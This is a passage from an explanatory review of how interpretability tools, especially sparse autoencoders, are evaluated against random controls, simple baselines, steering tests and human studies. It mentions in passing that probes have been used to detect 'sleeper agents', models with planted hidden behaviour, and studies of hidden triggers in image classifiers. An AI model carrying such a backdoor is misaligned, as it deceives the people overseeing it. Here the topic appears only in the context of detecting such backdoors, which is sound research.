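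Sparse probing scores fell less. Full training scored 0.221 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the frozen encoder scored 0.138 above it, or 62% as much. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because there are so many latents. Among 73,728 random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the test picks the one that fits best.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and become 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular one. Its similarity to a real feature can then reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a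 similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough for editing. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a real feature, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for much of the apparent equality between fully trained and restricted SAEs on causal editing. Full training was not significantly better than the soft-frozen decoder in any of six comparisons, but it beat the other restricted SAEs in 20 of 24.

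The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 on the later Gemma layer and 0.53 on Llama, so they were hardly editing anything there. One restricted SAE on Llama had zero explained variance and performed at chance on probing, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. Only on layer 12 of Gemma, where fully trained SAEs reached 0.72, does the score have much room to show a difference.

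Explained variance separated full training from every restricted version, but a high value doesn't mean the SAE found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent.

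They describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs, and advise researchers to consider the gap on each score separately. The appendix supports that advice better than it supports the word "match" in the abstract.

### Random models, frozen autoencoders and the 2018 tests

Heap and colleagues tested whether a score depends on what the language model learned, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it depends on what the SAE learned. The auto-interpretability score dropped when the encoder was random, but it often stayed high when the language model was random and the encoder had learned to pick out its words.

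Randomising the language model is the closer parallel to the saliency tests, but the comparison is less direct. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, and if the maps were nearly identical, that was evidence against the method that produced them. Heap and colleagues compared average scores, which can be the same for two SAEs even if they share no latents. Their result is therefore evidence against the score, and the entropy measurements suggest that the latents do depend on training.

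The frozen SAEs resemble the random pixel rankings in Hooker and colleagues' deletion benchmark, which show how good a score can be without learning. They have no exact parallel among the 2018 tests, because saliency methods such as the gradient have no trained parts of their own.

### Noise in the scores and later controls

Some of these gaps are about the size of the noise in the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated each evaluation five times on one SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Between two single evaluations, the smallest reliable difference was 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. In the frozen-SAE study, full training and the soft-frozen decoder, each run once, differed by 0.02 on auto-interpretability. That is barely above the 0.016 threshold, which may be different for other SAEs.

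Chanin also used artificial activations with known features to check what the scores measure. Sparse probing tracked the recovery of the features fairly well but reached its maximum too early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' match to the features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score for removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

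*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) also uses a random control, replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same width. Under a rule fixed in advance, the main claim would stand only if the trained encoder was significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. A fair random encoder is hard to build. The two encoders had similar average numbers of active latents (122.6 and 127.8), but the random encoder's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to calibrate it.

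*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports a measure that did distinguish a trained model from a random one. The paper uses SAEs that the research group EleutherAI trained in the same way on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on a copy with random weights. The measure, which describes how unevenly an SAE's directions are arranged, stayed close to its minimum for the random copy and was higher for the trained model in all ten layers. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the measure doesn't show what any of the latents mean.

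## What carries over to task tests of mechanistic interpretability

If a score is higher for a trained network than for a random one, it depends on something the network learned, but that doesn't make it useful. In 2025 several research groups tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simpler tools on practical tasks.

### Finding a concept with and without an SAE

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations. An ordinary linear probe learns a weight for every number in the activation vector. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already has a latent for the property, a probe built on latents has much less to learn, so it should work better with few examples or noisy labels.

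Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods that used the raw activations.

They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new test data. They compared this practitioner's performance with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing on the test data would have been unfair because adding a method, even a useless one, could then never lower the result. With SAE probes included, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

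Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where these probes should have had a bigger advantage, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. They often did worse than ordinary probes on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

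Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 for a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

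*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also shows how much the apparent value of a method depends on the baseline. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes a pattern in which the researchers at first believed promising results, then saw the improvement vanish once they found a strong baseline.

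None of this is evidence against looking inside the model, because a linear probe reads the same activations as an SAE. Researchers have used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models with planted hidden behaviour.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Steering a model means changing its activations while it writes, for example to bring a certain topic into the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared tools for detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. It used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

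In the detection test, each method scored texts for the presence of a concept. To make the test harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. The result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer. A language model judge scored the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of concept, instruction and fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0.

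| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling the model to include it. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detecting the concept and getting the model to include it.

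The word-count classifier never uses the language model's activations, so it serves the same purpose as the edge filter in the saliency benchmarks. It came within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical quirks in the texts, which a language model wrote. A latent's score of 0.917 on this test is therefore weak evidence that the latent reveals anything about the model's internals.

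Detection was also a poor proxy for steering. Among the methods in the table, the linear probe came second at detection and last at steering. Using labelled examples to pick latents made detection far better but did not improve steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a probe can pick up information that later layers never use. Changing that information would not affect the output.

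### Better labels and better latents

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions of the latents, which were written by a language model and often named single tokens instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with labels chosen by people. They took posts from eleven question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking, sports and law, where users tag their own posts. If a latent was active much more often in posts tagged "baseball" than in others, they labelled it "baseball". After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and used them to steer the larger Gemma model.

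On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. But LoRA was scored on the original concepts, and the forum tags were simpler. Prompting did better on the tags than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too.

The choice of latents also contributed to the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the selected latents steered better than randomly picked ones even with their old automatic descriptions. The study therefore shows that some latents steer well, but an engineer who needs a particular concept may not find a good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept.

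A low steering score can thus have several causes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. An SAE splits the network, and its labels describe the parts. A steering test measures both together, much as the fraud studies measured an explanation method together with its display.

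### Where SAEs have done better

Kantamneni and colleagues list a few successes. In one, when labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In another, researchers used SAEs to find and remove bias in classifiers, and in a third, to identify misaligned features in a model trained to judge answers. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study examined a single example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour.

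The negative results also come mainly from tasks where the concept is known in advance. To train a probe or compute a difference in means, an engineer has to name the concept and collect examples of it. An SAE produces its latents without being given any concepts, so it might reveal one that nobody thought to look for. The experiments with planted tags in X-rays showed a similar gap between checking for a suspected fault and discovering an unsuspected one. There is less evidence on discovery, but simple methods did about as well as SAEs when Kantamneni and colleagues looked for unknown flaws in their datasets.

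### Which lessons apply

Task tests of mechanistic interpretability also need a baseline, and newer tools need baselines of their own. Activation verbalisers, for example, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbaliser may reconstruct the original text from the activations and guess the answer from that text, and they cite recent studies that found such failures to be severe and widespread. A natural control is a language model given only the text. If it answers equally well, the verbaliser's answers are not evidence about the other model's computation.

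Distrust of plausible explanations also carries over, since a tidy description of a latent can be wrong, but descriptions can still help. In the probing study, an SAE probe classified sentences by whether they contained the phrase "living room". One of its eight latents had the description "mentions of living rooms" and another "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". OpenAI's o1, a language model, ranked the latents by relevance from their descriptions alone. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the probe's score on unfamiliar texts by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task. For a third task, the paper reports a gain of 0.077 but concludes that the probe needed all eight latents, and these two findings are hard to reconcile.

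Ratings by a language model deserve the same caution as ratings by people. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their language model judge gave zero points for topic to several steered texts that matched the intended topic. Danish students in a small trial tended to rate some qualities more generously than a language model did, though there was no clear evidence that the model favoured one steering method over another.

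Researchers have not validated the usual SAE scores as proxies for performance on these tasks. The post on SAE probing warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct artificial activations fairly well and still miss most of the true features. The less sparse SAEs gave better probes, and sparsity made little difference to steering in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, even though sparsity should make latents easier to understand.

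Over-reliance also has a counterpart, which is a researcher accepting a wrong account of a component. These comparisons show whether a tool works, but none of them measured whether people notice when it doesn't, because a computer or a language model did all the scoring.

### What is different about internal components

Participants in most user studies had a few seconds or minutes for each case, while an interpretability researcher may spend months on one network. In the apartment experiments, for example, the researchers saw the model's weakness in its coefficients, but the participants did not. Null results from hurried lay people are therefore weak evidence about experts who have time to investigate.

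The intended user may also be an AI agent, as when o1 chose among the latents. A test with a language model can then be application-grounded rather than a substitute for a user study, provided that it uses the same agent and the same job. The result might not hold for a different agent, and it is weak evidence about whether a person could use the same descriptions.

A saliency map explains one output, but a description of a latent is meant to hold for every text the model might read, so its measured accuracy depends heavily on which texts the tester picks. Even a correct description may be of little help in predicting the model's next output, which depends on thousands of other components. Participants in the hotel review study had this problem even with a few dozen words. Asking people to predict the output from one latent would therefore be too hard a test of the description, but if they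 predict only the latent's activity, the test doesn't show whether the latent affects the output.

The biggest advantage of mechanistic claims is that researchers can check them by intervening. If a latent is supposed to make the model write about law, they can switch it off and see whether the model still does. That makes the claim easy to verify, which is what Fok and Weld wanted from an explanation.

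Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that a model may carry the same information along several routes, so switching one off may change nothing even if the model normally uses it. They recommend comparing the effect with that of switching off random components of the same size, and checking whether unrelated behaviour changes too.

An explanation can pass such tests without being the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two formulas for it are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

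To test such a candidate, researchers change an intermediate step in the formula, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on this network, and each passed perfectly in several different places. Many different parts of the network could also reproduce its behaviour without error. Larger networks might allow fewer competing explanations, but nobody can search those networks exhaustively.

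### One latent, three tests

Suppose a language model describes an SAE latent as "legal text", but the latent is active only on passages containing "pursuant to". These passages make up a fifth of legal passages, and legal passages make up 2% of all text.

The functionally grounded test is the auto-interpretability score. The 50 active passages are all legal, so the judge gets them right. On average, fewer than one of the 50 random inactive passages is legal, so the judge gets nearly all of those right too. The score is about 0.99, but anyone using the latent to find legal text would miss 80% of it.

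A test that starts from the concept would expose the problem, because the latent would be active on about ten of 50 legal passages. Jørgensen and Hansen's method of labelling law forum posts would not be a good check here. Every post is about law, so the tags can separate contracts from copyright but not legal text from other text.

In a human-grounded test, lay people predict when the latent is active. Some get the description, some get ten example passages marked active or inactive, and some get both. If the test passages are 20 contracts with the phrase and 20 recipes, people who saw only the description will be right every time. If they are 20 contracts with the phrase and 20 contracts without it, the same people will answer "active" to all 40 and be right half the time. People who saw only the examples may have noticed the phrase and could do much better than people who saw only the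 description.

For the application-grounded test, suppose a company's AI writes emails to customers, and 100 of every 1,000 contain unwanted legal jargon. Two groups of engineers try to fix the fault. Both have the usual tools, such as prompts and fine-tuning, but only one group also gets the latent and its description.

| | With the latent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty emails fixed (of 100) | 80 | 70 |
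| Good emails spoiled (of 900) | 60 | 9 |
| Bad emails remaining (of 1,000) | 80 | 39 |

The group with the latent fixes more of the faulty emails but ends up with twice as many bad emails, perhaps because turning the latent down also damages emails that need a legal phrase. A third group could get a random latent with the same description. If its results matched the first group's, the latent itself would have contributed nothing.

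These numbers are invented, but Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. For every method, steering more strongly made the model follow its instructions less well.

### Testing people on internal components

Task tests with people are less common than formal scores. A study by Casper and colleagues on hidden triggers in an image classifier came close to such a test. Pictures of what internal neurons respond to helped people less than pictures made for the output class.

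Barez and colleagues propose a protocol with four tasks. In the prediction task, people see an explanation of a component or mechanism and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. In the identification task, they see faulty outputs and look for the cause, with or without an explanation. In the intervention task, they use explanations to propose fixes, and the experimenters count how many work. In the agreement task, several people each write an explanation, for example by summarising the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and the experimenters compare these explanations with each other and with a machine's description.

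For the prediction task, the measure is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}),$$

which builds in the comparison that many earlier studies lacked. The measure for debugging has the same form, with "error fixed" in place of "correct". In the email example, it would be 80% − 70%, or 10 points in favour of the latent, because it doesn't count the good emails that the engineers spoiled.

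People doing the identification task also know that something has gone wrong. In the 2022 X-ray and dog study, a warning changed how people judged a faulty model, so success on this task may not carry over to faults that nobody suspects. Deliberately wrong explanations and explanations written by a colleague would be useful controls, but the four tasks include neither.

Agreement between people needs careful measurement, because two people can agree often by chance. Suppose each of two raters marks 10 of 100 latents as "about law", and they give the same answer on 90. By chance alone they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Barez and colleagues suggest, is the share of the remaining room they have covered:

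$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44 .$$

Even perfect agreement would only show that people read the evidence the same way. If the passages that activate a latent most strongly all happened to be contracts, everyone could agree on the label "legal text" and be wrong about the latent.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are expensive and that the results depend on who takes part. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor, and vice versa. The usual advice to test with the intended user applies here, but for many mechanistic tools that user is the researcher.

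### Should tasks decide what counts as progress?

Kantamneni and colleagues think SAEs should be judged by how well they work on practical tasks. They argue that if SAEs really advance understanding, the benefit should show up on a "real, hard-to-fake" task of controlling or explaining a model. Because there are no correct answers to check against, researchers can improve a score such as reconstruction loss without understanding the model any better. The post about the study also treats progress on practical applications as the main goal. Google DeepMind's team acted on a similar view when it moved effort away from SAEs.

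A young science can discover something true before anyone has a use for it, which is a reason to be patient with mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, a mathematical technique for working with waves, where a person would carry digits. This is a discovery about how networks can compute, even if it never improves a product. Sharkey and colleagues also say the field needs better concepts and methods before it can deliver many of its benefits, so a failure on today's tasks may reflect immature tools.

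But in the same review, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in terms of tasks, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, a scientific claim must yield successful predictions even if it doesn't lead to a product.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take their criteria from the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation must refer to real parts of the model, describe a causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they prefer those that are simple, cover many observations with the same ideas, or appeal to general laws. They also value fruitfulness, which means success beyond the data the explanation was built on. Usefulness on a practical task is one form of fruitfulness.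 They consider fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. For an explanation $E$, they write this balance as

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The description "legal text" in the example is easy to vary. Adding "containing 'pursuant to'" makes it a little longer and, given enough passages, far more accurate. A researcher could discover this without any engineering task.

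Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these criteria to criticise SAE explanations because researchers can add latents, or let more of them be active at once, without a clear reason. Some latents also have little effect on the model's output, so their activity is effectively a free parameter. They fault explanations based on circuits (groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour) for treating each circuit separately and offering few general laws. These ratings are their own assessments, and researchers who measure simplicity differently might rank the methods differently.

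The two approaches differ most when several explanations work equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two contradictory published accounts of the same model on the same algorithmic task. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that requires explanations only to support prediction or control. An engineer who holds this position could use either account of the "exclusive or" network. A scientist who wants to know which steps the network takes could not accept both, and testing its outputs on ordinary inputs would not show which steps it takes.

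Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 rule resolves part of this dispute, because the two sides often defend different claims. The Fourier result is a claim about one network's algorithm, so a failed steering test would not refute it. The claim that SAEs will help companies monitor their models for harmful requests is about a task, and linear probes are already the baseline that SAEs have to beat.
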